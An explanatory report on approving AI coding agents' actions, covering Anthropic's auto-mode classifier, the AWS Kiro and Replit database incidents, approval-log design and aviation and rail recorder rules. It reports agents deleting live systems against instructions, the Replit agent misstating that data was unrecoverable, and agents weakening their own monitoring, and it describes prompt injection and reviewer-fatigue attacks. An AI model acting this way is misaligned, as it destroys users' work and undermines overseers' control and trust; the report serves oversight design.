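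One such prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py". The command is a routine way to install software, but it runs whatever code the file contains, so a user who approves it without opening the file has agreed to run code they haven't seen.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real work from May and June 2026. It began with sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used only accounts that had opted in to letting the company use their data. An AI model then scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a company's live database.

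Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those that used manual approval contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used auto mode. The rate was higher for manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This addresses the main weakness of the seeded test, since these users had real code at stake. But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and serious harm is presumably much rarer in ordinary ones. The two groups may also have been doing different work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live infrastructure. If other users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because they involve riskier systems.

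Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it compared or whether it adjusted for the type of work. The figures also don't show whether a person looked at each harmful command, because a saved rule can let a command through in Manual mode without a prompt. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm, though it is better evidence that manual approval doesn't reliably prevent it.

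### Where developers put their attention

An independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents also suggests that programmers who are careful about code can be much less careful about permissions (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code.

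Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, possibly because they used agents more. Still, the finding gives little support to the idea that warning people about the risks will make them read the prompts.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and spent their effort on planning beforehand and reviewing the results. Many treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

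This may help explain why Claude Code's users reject so many plans and so few commands. Plans are written for people to read, and correcting them early saves work later. But an agent can depart from its plan, so reviewing the plan carefully doesn't guarantee that the commands are safe. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when the developers were giving agents fairly small tasks. Plans may be an even weaker guide to overnight work.

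Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that someone who keeps approving a type of request may be tired of the prompts rather than happy with the action. A tool that learns from past approvals could therefore turn a tired user's habit into a permanent rule.

Having users write the rules in advance doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either asking them to approve each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when prompted.

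### Measuring approvers or asking them less

If a company learns that its programmers miss most dangerous commands, it can try to help them catch more of them, or it can ask for their approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for asking less often. It compares two hypothetical safeguards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because it exhausts the reviewer.

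Anthropic's figures can illustrate the argument. Suppose an agent attempts four dangerous commands in a day. If all four are among 500 prompts and a tired reviewer catches 5% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops 0.2 on average. If a filter selects five prompts, including three of the four dangerous commands, and a fresh reviewer catches 17%, the reviewer stops about 0.5. The second arrangement is better, even though one dangerous command never reaches the reviewer, but both let most of the dangerous commands through. Asking less often is therefore not enough unless the remaining prompts are also easier to judge.

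Attackers can also exploit frequent prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Auto mode blocks a risky action instead of asking the user about it. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task or checks with the user. If the user isn't paying attention, the blocked action usually doesn't happen, whereas an inattentive user in Manual mode tends to click "Yes". The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves.

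In its earlier article, Anthropic reported testing the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

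That article called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. The August announcement still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired, made 720 such attacks on Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from following a software package's instructions to install a second, malicious package.

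The two responses also work together, because a company can run seeded tests on a classifier. It can run thousands of them, whereas human reviewers might tire of the tests or resent them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic examples of those the classifier had missed. After Anthropic made changes, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Such testing is particularly important for a classifier because its blind spots affect every user at once, rather than one project as a tired programmer's mistake does.

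The evidence favours asking people for fewer approvals during routine coding. People should still closely review the few actions that could do serious, lasting damage. The prompts for those actions should explain the consequences, and seeded tests should first show that people can judge them. Anthropic's test offers little reason to make people approve other actions.

### What is left to record

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans from 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic, newer versions start in auto mode on every plan in a terminal or the VS Code editor, unless a setting, an organisation's policy or an unsupported model prevents it. One engineer told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. Those seven hours may include no human approvals to log, but people still make decisions that affect what the agent can do.

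The first is the choice of mode. Claude Code's log records when someone changes the mode during a session, with the old and new modes. An investigator also needs to know which mode the session started in, and whether the programmer or the employer chose it or it was Anthropic's default, because a programmer who switched off every safeguard is more responsible for the result than one who never changed the settings.

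Users now also give permission in ordinary sentences. If a user tells the agent not to publish any code, the classifier treats this as a reason to block publishing. The classifier can also lift some blocks if the user clearly approves a specific action. These messages may be the best evidence of what the user authorised, but the company's log leaves out their text by default. This is reasonable because messages can contain passwords or private remarks, but a company could keep the text under restricted access and open it only after an incident.

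The classifier rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, but Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. Anthropic warns that this can remove an instruction the user gave earlier. The agent might then do something the user had forbidden hours before. Without the original message and a copy of what the classifier received, the user would have trouble proving that they had forbidden it.

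A user can look through a list of actions the classifier recently blocked and approve one for another attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. An approval after a block is much more informative than one of the 97%, because the classifier has just flagged what the agent was doing. The log should keep the classifier's reason alongside the user's answer, to show whether the user knew about the block.

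Interruptions are also useful evidence. Wu and colleagues cite data from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. A log of approvals alone would make the experienced users look less involved, though they may have been supervising more selectively.

Finally, someone has to check the classifier's decisions. Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May included a block, and reviewing those transcripts would reveal false alarms. The classifier's most dangerous mistakes are among the actions it allowed, so a company also needs to review a random sample of allowed actions. The current log makes this harder because "config" can mean that the classifier approved an action, that a saved rule approved it, or that Claude Code treats the tool as safe.

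The Gusto engineer who checks his riskiest work by hand told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Holding him responsible is fair if he chose the mode and knows its limits, but it is less fair to do the same to a programmer whose employer chose auto mode and whose log can't show which software approved the harmful command.

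## Amazon's cloud outage: the agent's error or the user's?

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working after an engineer let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026 and linked it to the agent. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error". Neither account makes clear what, if anything, the engineer approved, which matters most in deciding how much to blame the engineer.

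### Two accounts of the outage

The Financial Times based its report on four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises that report and prints Amazon's reply. Amazon gave further details to The Stack and GeekWire.

| | Sources in the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's action | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Doesn't describe it, but calls the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" |
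| Permissions | Kiro had the same permissions as its operator | The engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and no second person had to approve them | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Disruption | A customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours | Only Cost Explorer was affected, in one region in mainland China |
| Other incidents | A second outage involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer | The second event happened elsewhere in Amazon, not at AWS |

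Cost Explorer lets customers track what they spend on cloud services. Amazon said that its computing, storage and database services kept running and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. The harm was therefore small, even if the outage lasted 13 hours.

The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the agent chose to delete the environment and the engineer's role allowed it. Amazon's explanation covers only the role, but either narrower permissions or a better choice by the agent would have prevented the outage.

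Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The permissions would have allowed that, but this doesn't show that the agent contributed nothing. An engineer fixing the same problem by hand might never have considered deleting a live environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statement includes no error rates.

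"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. If an administrator gave the role too many permissions and the engineer didn't know, blaming the engineer would make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Blaming the engineer would be fairer if they picked a powerful role to save time.

A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" and that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody specifically approved the deletion. However, the employee was anonymous and was describing both outages at once. Amazon's point about Kiro's default doesn't contradict the employee, since users can change which actions need their authorisation.

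What both sides have said is consistent with three different events. The engineer may have read a request to delete a live environment and approved it, which would be a serious mistake. They may have told Kiro earlier to run commands without asking, a more ordinary risk that many programmers take. Or Kiro may have gone ahead when its settings required it to ask, in which case the fault lay mainly with Amazon's product.

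### The peer-review rule

After the outage, Amazon introduced staff training and "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to the live systems customers use). The Decoder argues that adding these safeguards only afterwards fits poorly with the claim that user error alone was to blame. Companies often add controls after a human mistake, so the timing doesn't prove that the agent was at fault. It does suggest that the engineer, much like Citigroup's trader in London, was working without a reasonable safeguard.

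The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. A peer who approves an engineer's access for the afternoon hasn't approved a deletion that the agent proposes an hour later. Even a peer who sees the proposed deletion may approve it by reflex, as most testers in Anthropic's study did.

Separately, Amazon's retail business tightened its reviews after outages on its shopping site in March 2026. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 important systems, during which engineers had to document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers also needed a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools.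 None of these accounts gives data on whether the extra reviews prevented outages.

Restricting the agent's access is more dependable. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs Kiro's own service uses an agent to investigate alarms. The agent can read data in the team's AWS accounts but can't change it, and reading makes up 96.9% of its tool use. The system logs every step and links each of the agent's claims to the query behind it. An engineer then decides what to do. An agent with read-only access can't delete an environment, even if someone answers a prompt carelessly. But read-only access is only enough to investigate a fault, and a person or an agent with more access still has to fix it.

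### What an approval record should contain

A standing permission, such as an engineer's access role or a setting that lets an agent run commands without asking, allows a class of future actions. A specific approval is a "yes" to one described action. The difference matters after a failure because a person who gave a standing permission never saw the action that caused the harm.

Standing permissions matter more as agents do more work unattended. In August 2026 Amazon released Kiro Crew, an open-source system that runs several Kiro agents at once. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026), the agents can investigate incidents and carry out migrations without active supervision.

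To settle a dispute like Amazon's, an investigator would first need the instruction in the person's own words. "Find out why the cost reports are slow" doesn't authorise a deletion, but "rebuild the environment from scratch" arguably does. The agent's summary is a poor substitute because it may contain the misunderstanding that led to the accident.

The record should list the standing permissions in force at that moment, who granted each one and when. At AWS, this would show who gave the engineer's role overly broad permissions. Investigators can't rely on the current settings, since someone may have tightened them after the accident.

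It should also contain the exact action the agent proposed, including the system it would affect and the contents of any script it would run. LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act* describes an agent that investigates errors in customers' records, drafts the exact correction and posts it in a chat thread with "Approve" and "Reject" buttons. A person who clicks "Approve" agrees to that specific correction rather than to any fix the agent might choose.

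As the Citigroup case showed, the record also needs to include a copy of what was on the screen. AWS says Kiro displays a command in the session so the user can approve it before it runs. The public accounts of the December outage don't establish whether the engineer saw such a prompt. If the engineer did, an investigator would want to know whether the prompt named the live environment or showed only a command that would affect it.

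The entry for the person's answer should give the time the prompt appeared and the exact time of the answer. It should also distinguish "yes, once" from "yes, and don't ask again", since the second creates a standing permission.

Investigators then need to know whether anyone could still have stopped the action. The record should show when it started, when it became irreversible and whether a stop control was working. An engineer who watches a deletion run for ten minutes without intervening is more at fault than one who has only two seconds to stop it.

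Finally, the record should show what ran, according to the system that carried out the command. This can differ from what the person approved, for example if someone changed a script after the approval but before the script ran.

Amazon's internal review of the outage may contain much of this information. Amazon says it holds such reviews whether or not customers were affected, but The Stack found that the company publishes a full account of only about one incident a year. The EU AI Act's logging duties don't cover most coding agents.

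### One incident, two logs

In an invented case, an online shop loses its database of customer orders, and the company's log contains one relevant line, "approved by J. Smith, 14:02". An investigator would probably conclude that Smith, an engineer, had authorised the deletion. The company might give Smith a warning and tell everyone else to read prompts more carefully.

Now suppose the company had kept the full record.

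| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | 13:40: "The sales report fails on the test system. Rebuild the test database if you need to." |
| Standing permissions | The agent used Smith's role, which could delete live databases. A manager had widened the role in March for a weekend's work and never reversed the change. |
| Proposed action | Run a script that deletes and recreates the database named in a settings file. The file named the live database. |
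| Screen | "Rebuild database?" and the script's name, but not the database's |
| Answer | "Yes, once" at 14:02:11, nine seconds after the prompt appeared |
| Chance to stop | Deletion began at 14:02:12 and was irreversible two seconds later |
| What ran | The script deleted the live database |

Smith had agreed to rebuild the test database and had no reason to think the prompt referred to anything else. A very careful engineer would have opened the script and the settings file, and nine seconds was hardly enough time to do that, so Smith bears some of the blame. But the manager's forgotten change and the uninformative prompt were more serious failings, and a warning to Smith would not fix them. The company should narrow the role, display the name of the database and delay deletions long enough for someone to cancel them.

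The full record could also make Smith look worse. Suppose the screen had read "Permanently delete the LIVE order database?" and everything else, including the one-line log, had stayed the same. Approving the request would then have been a grave mistake, because nine seconds is plenty of time to read that sentence and Smith had asked for work on the test system only. The manager would still be at fault for leaving the role too broad.

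Keeping this much detail for every command would be expensive and expose passwords and private data. A company could limit the full record to actions that change or delete something in a live system, where the potential harm justifies the cost.

### Replit: no approval to examine

Even a perfect approval log would have shown little about a database deletion in July 2025, because the AI agent acted without asking. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with the coding company Replit's agent. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

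Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", a period when nothing was supposed to change. SaaStr says it had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

The user's responsibility is much easier to judge here than in the Amazon case. Lemkin's instructions clearly forbade the deletion, so his messages are the best evidence in his favour. An empty approval log would support him only if investigators could rule out a missing entry. It would also help to know what the agent could do. Replit used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr admits it hadn't realised. SaaStr also found it impossible to enforce a freeze on the platform, so the freeze depended entirely on the agent following instructions.

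When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". These statements are weak evidence of why the deletion happened, though news reports treated them as a confession. The agent also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it himself. An investigator should treat an agent's explanation as a lead to check against the commands that ran.

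Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its tools for restoring data and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without changing anything. SaaStr thinks the separation would have prevented the deletion, but doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze. Before a developer publishes database changes, Replit now also flags any that could remove data, and lets the developer test the app on a migrated copy of the live database. Separating the databases is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions or the developer paying attention.

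### Keeping the record trustworthy

Even a detailed record is of little use as evidence if someone can change it unnoticed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a dispute over an internal document about the retail outages of March 2026. The Financial Times saw two versions. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss them. The edit may have corrected a mistake, since Amazon maintains that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. An edit history showing who removed the reference, when and why would help investigators tell whether it was a correction or a cover-up.

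For approval logs, a common technique is to chain the entries together. Software calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry 3 = H(entry 3, hash of entry 2)

If someone changes "no" to "yes" in entry 2, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor. The chain can show that an entry was edited later, but not that it was false when the software wrote it or that the software failed to write an entry at all.

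False entries are a particular danger when an agent and a person share an account. If the agent works under Smith's login, the log may record the agent's commands as Smith's. In the worst case, the agent could approve its own request and the log would record the approval as Smith's. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, but the tools may not have shared the operator's login. Each agent should have its own identity, linked in the log to the person it is working for, and people should give approvals through a channel the agent can't use.

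Agents also need to be kept away from the log itself. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

A company should also check that it can find its records before it needs them. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* recommends a regular exercise in which staff pick one recent decision that AI influenced and reconstruct it within a time limit. They must produce the input, the output, any human edits, the system's version and settings, the sources it relied on and the name of the person responsible for the review. The article suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. If staff fail the drill, the company should fix the gap and repeat the test, though failure isn't proof of wrongdoing.

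Such a drill might have exposed the indexing problem that Tesla blamed for failing to find the Key Largo snapshot. An outsider should choose the case, because staff could otherwise pick one with unusually tidy records. The team should also have to explain what the overseer knew and agreed to, since a company could retrieve "approved by J. Smith, 14:02" in five minutes without knowing what Smith had approved.

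## Cockpit recorders and locomotive cameras: rules on who may use a recording

An employer that keeps a full record of its engineers' approvals also has to decide who may read it and for what purpose. Airlines, regulators and pilots' unions have argued about the same question for cockpit recordings since the 1960s. Pilots, who spend much of each flight supervising an autopilot, accepted the recorders on the understanding that only accident investigators would use them. American railways may use footage of their train crews much more freely.

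### What the recorders capture

A cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech, their radio calls and background sounds such as alarms and clicking switches. A flight data recorder stores measurements of the aircraft, including its speed, the position of its controls and whether the autopilot was on. Newer American airliners must record at least 88 measurements. Investigators can line up the two recordings to compare what the automation did with what the pilots said about it.

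These records can clear pilots as well as incriminate them. People first blamed the pilots for two Boeing crashes. In one of them, off Indonesia in 2018, flight data showed that the crew had countered the automated system more than 20 times.

Cockpit voice recorders and flight data recorders don't show who moved a switch. In June 2025, Air India Flight 171 crashed just after take-off, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to the investigators' preliminary report, both engines' fuel switches moved to the cut-off position within about a second of each other. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't. The report didn't identify which pilot said what or who had moved the switches.

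Cockpit voice recorders also record over their oldest sound. American airliners long had to keep only the last two hours, which is too short if the aircraft flies on after an incident. Investigators lost a recording this way in 2023, after an American Airlines jet taxied onto an active runway at New York's JFK airport and then continued its flight (One Mile at a Time, *FAA Extends Cockpit Voice Recorder Rule To 25 Hours, Despite Pilot Pushback*). They also lost the recording from Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 after a panel came off the aircraft's side in January 2024. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has since extended the minimum to 25 hours. In July 2026 it issued a safety alert on preserving recordings after an accident (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss*).

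A 25-hour recording contains far more private conversation than a two-hour one, nearly all of it irrelevant to any accident. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest US pilots' union, objected that the law requires the NTSB to protect recordings but doesn't stop airlines or others from disclosing them.

### Legal protections and their exceptions

ALPA had reason to be wary. HeraldNet's *pilots fight cockpit cameras* reports that when pilots agreed to voice recorders in the 1960s, they were told that investigators would use the tapes only after accidents and that the public would never hear them. In 1989 a news programme played the recording from Delta Flight 1141, which had crashed on take-off at Dallas-Fort Worth. The following year, Congress rewrote the law on using such recordings in court.

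The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Countries may not release cockpit recordings, witness statements or crew members' medical information for other purposes unless a "competent authority", such as a court, decides that the case for releasing them outweighs the case for withholding them.

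AIN's *Aviation Heeds Lessons from ICAO Annex 13* (2023) explains that the authority deciding whether to release a record weighs nine factors, including what the requester plans to do with it, whether the people concerned consented, and whether the accident may have involved gross negligence or criminal intent. Protection for a cockpit recording begins when the accident happens and continues after the final report.

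Countries have to write these protections into their own laws, and many haven't. An ICAO presentation published by SKYbrary (2020), an aviation safety website, reported 49% worldwide compliance on whether a country's legislation bars the release of recordings for other purposes. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, warns in *protection of all cockpit recordings* that Annex 13 itself doesn't clearly cover video from a mobile phone or a pilot's own camera.

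The U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit audio or video but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. Under another section of the Code, a judge may release a recording to the parties in a lawsuit only after examining it in private and finding that the transcripts aren't enough for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary. The judge must then limit its use to that case and seal it if it becomes evidence. The parties to a civil suit for damages can't use the NTSB's accident report as evidence.

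FAA rules also prevent the agency from using a voice recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. None of this stops an airline from disciplining a pilot, although union contracts often restrict it.

### Routine flight data

Airlines can use flight-data programmes to find problems before a crash. Software scans data from ordinary flights for warning signs, such as a landing approach that is too fast. Airlines normally remove the pilots' names before analysts see the data. If analysts need to know why a crew did something, a gatekeeper, often a union representative, can identify the pilots and talk to them in confidence.

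The FAA has promised not to use data from FAA-approved programmes for enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. A similar programme covers pilots' own reports of mistakes. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report and excludes those that appear to involve crime, substance abuse or deliberate disregard for safety.

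These programmes give pilots a reason to cooperate and let airlines find patterns across thousands of flights. An accident recording covers only the crew that crashed, but data from many flights can show that many crews approach one airport too fast, in which case the problem is probably the procedure there.

### The Halifax recording

In March 2015 an Air Canada flight carrying 138 people landed 740 feet short of the runway at Halifax in a snowstorm. Several people were hurt, and 25 went to hospital. Passengers sued the airline, its pilots, the aircraft's manufacturer, the airport and others.

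The manufacturer asked for the voice recording for its defence. Canada's Transportation Safety Board, which had investigated the accident, held the only copy and refused to release it. The airline and the pilots also opposed its release. The trial judge listened to it in private and ordered its disclosure. Seven of the nine Supreme Court of Canada judges upheld that order in *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022).

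Canadian law requires a judge to weigh how relevant and necessary a recording is to a fair trial against the effects of disclosure on pilots' privacy and aviation safety. The two dissenting judges thought the trial judge should have let the Board argue its case in private. According to the Commercial Litigation Blog, the order restricted access to the parties and their experts, consultants, insurers and lawyers.

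The outcome seems fair, because the manufacturer would otherwise have had to defend itself without some of the best evidence. But it also means nobody can honestly promise pilots that a recording will never reach a court. The Board's custody at least prevented one party from controlling the evidence, the way Tesla controlled it after the Key Largo crash.

### Just culture

Confidential reporting programmes work only if people believe an honest report won't end their careers. Just culture sets out whom an organisation will protect. In the version popularised by David Marx, an American safety consultant, an employer sorts conduct into three kinds. **Human error** is a slip, such as entering the wrong altitude, and the employer should support the person and look for ways to prevent a repeat. **At-risk behaviour** is a shortcut whose danger the person doesn't recognise or wrongly believes is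 justified. The employer should coach them and remove whatever made the shortcut attractive. **Recklessness** is consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk, and it can warrant punishment. The amount of harm that resulted shouldn't affect how the employer classifies the conduct.

A reviewer who approves a deletion because the screen didn't show the database's name has made an error. A reviewer who stops reading prompts because 500 arrive each day is taking a risky shortcut, and the employer should reduce the number of prompts. A reviewer who sees that a command will destroy customers' data and approves it to get home early is reckless.

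A shortcut is often hard to tell from recklessness because the difference lies in what the person was thinking. The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, which means considering whether someone else with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing one person is unlikely to prevent the next accident.

Overseer records can make this test much less speculative. In Anthropic's seeded test, 86% of testers approved a dangerous command, so a programmer who did so in similar conditions would have made a common mistake. Uber couldn't compare Vasquez with her colleagues in this way because it hadn't logged the video checks that found nothing wrong. Common behaviour can still be dangerous, and the employer has more to explain if most reviewers would have failed.

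Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, argues that who decides whether someone's conduct was acceptable matters more than how the rules define acceptable conduct. A manager who set an impossible quota, for example, has an interest in calling a tired reviewer reckless. The FAA's reporting programme addresses this by giving the union a seat on the committee that reviews reports. EU law requires aviation employers to consult staff representatives before they adopt just-culture rules.

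Some people object that these protections shield the people and companies responsible for an accident. In July 2026 India's accident investigators told the Supreme Court that they would not release the flight data or voice transcript from the Air India crash, arguing that releasing sensitive material could damage this investigation and future ones. Bereaved relatives asked how they could trust a summary they couldn't check, according to The Pioneer's *AI-171 crash victims’ kin seek black box data* (2026). One asked why investigators had published part of the cockpit conversation a month after the crash if it was so sensitive, and whether they had meant to shift the blame onto the pilots.

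The pilots' relatives make a strong argument that once investigators publish one incriminating exchange, the families also need the rest of the conversation. The American rule is better here, because it keeps the audio private but requires the NTSB to publish every part of the transcript it considers relevant.

Just culture can also break down when prosecutors get involved, because an airline's promise doesn't bind them. Dutch prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a 1998 near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in which nobody was hurt. Controllers' representatives said that incident reports then fell by about half. A drop in reports after a prosecution is more likely to reflect reluctance to report than fewer mistakes. Yet few people would want immunity for a pilot who tried to crash an aircraft, so some exception for serious crimes is unavoidable.

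### The dispute over cockpit cameras

The NTSB has recommended cameras in airliners' cockpits since April 2000, when it was investigating the 1999 crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 into the Atlantic. According to The Air Current, the Egyptian authorities refused to accept that the crash might have been deliberate. The NTSB now wants airlines to fit crash-protected image recorders to existing aircraft as well as new ones.

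The best argument for cockpit video is that sound and flight data leave out much of what the pilots saw and did. When a cargo jet crashed in Texas in 2019, killing three people, the NTSB concluded that the co-pilot had accidentally selected full power and become disoriented. But it couldn't determine everything the captain had done or what the displays were showing, and said a camera might have supplied this, Air Freight News reports. Cockpit video of a 2023 helicopter crash helped Australian investigators establish that the pilot had been distracted, according to The Independent's *Air India crash reignites decades-old debate*.

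Pilots' unions reply that the existing recorders are sufficient, that cameras invade privacy and that airlines could use the footage for discipline. ALPA also told FlightGlobal that images are "subject to misinterpretation" and that better flight data would be a wiser investment. The warning is reasonable. The photograph from the San Antonio BlueCruise crash made the driver look half asleep, and investigators needed the gaze log to correct this. But the risk of misinterpretation is a reason to compare video with other records, which airliners already have.

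The unions' fear of wider use is harder to answer, because the NTSB has argued that recorders and flight-data programmes would let operators regularly evaluate crews' actions. Pilots who remember the promise about voice recorders can reasonably suspect that cameras installed to investigate accidents would soon be used for other purposes.

One possible compromise is to point the cameras away from the pilots' heads and shoulders. Investigators would still see the displays, the switches and the hands that moved them, but not where the pilots were looking. Such footage might have resolved the central question about the Air India crash. The FAA told Insurance Journal (2022) that it was also helping to define systems that capture the pilots' displays and the positions of switches. These recordings would resemble the screen record that would have helped Citigroup's trader, and they intrude far less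 than filming someone's face.

For now, the FAA encourages cockpit cameras but doesn't require them, citing privacy, security and cost. Canada's transport ministry promised in 2003 to require them, then said in 2005 that any rule would depend on international agreement, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2026).

The argument over cockpit cameras resumed on 30 September 2026, when a flydubai co-pilot attacked the captain with an axe on a flight to Tel Aviv, allegedly trying to crash the aircraft. The plane fell 16,000 feet in 30 seconds, according to *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack* (Payne and Plucinska, 2026). Video would be excellent evidence of such an attack, but a camera is unlikely to deter someone willing to die. The main argument for cockpit cameras is therefore that investigators could learn from the recordings.

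### Cameras in American locomotives

American passenger railways must have cameras facing the crew in every lead locomotive by 12 October 2027. Two fatal accidents did much to bring about this requirement. In 2008 a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, California, was texting when he passed a red signal, and 25 people died in the collision. In 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia after entering a 50 mph curve at 106 mph, killing eight. The driver couldn't remember what had happened, and investigators spent weeks examining his phone records before they ruled out phone use.

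Congress ordered the cameras in 2015, and the Federal Railroad Administration issued the final rule, *Locomotive Image and Audio Recording Devices for Passenger Trains*, in 2023. The camera must cover the controls and everywhere the crew would normally be, except the toilet, and record at least five frames a second whenever the train is moving. The system must keep at least the last 12 hours of footage in crash-resistant memory or equally secure remote storage.

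After a reportable accident, the railway must preserve the recording for a year and either supply it in a readable format or provide the tools to play it. A rule like this would have helped Ford's investigators. The railway may analyse the footage itself only if it keeps an untouched copy. Anyone who deliberately disables the system or alters its data faces a fine and a ban from safety-sensitive work.

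*Locomotive image and audio recording devices*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, permits seven uses of the footage. Some are narrow, such as investigating accidents, crimes and suspected terrorism. But a railway may also use the footage to investigate any violation of its own operating rules and to test whether employees follow them.

| Record | Minimum length | Can the people recorded face penalties because of it? |
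|---|---|---|
| US cockpit voice recorder | 2 hours, rising to 25 | Not from the FAA; airlines depend on contracts and company policy |
| FAA-approved flight-data programme | Set by the programme | From the FAA, only for criminal or deliberate acts |
| Passenger locomotive camera | 12 hours | Yes, including for breaking company rules |

The restrictions on using cockpit recordings in lawsuits also cover recorders in surface vehicles, so a train driver's manager may be able to watch footage that an injured passenger's lawyer would struggle to obtain.

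Train crews have some protection. The 2015 law forbids railways from using the recordings to retaliate against employees, and the rules require railways to select employees at random when using footage for routine tests. Railways must also record the result of each test, who was tested and who carried it out, so an investigator can see how many tests found nothing wrong.

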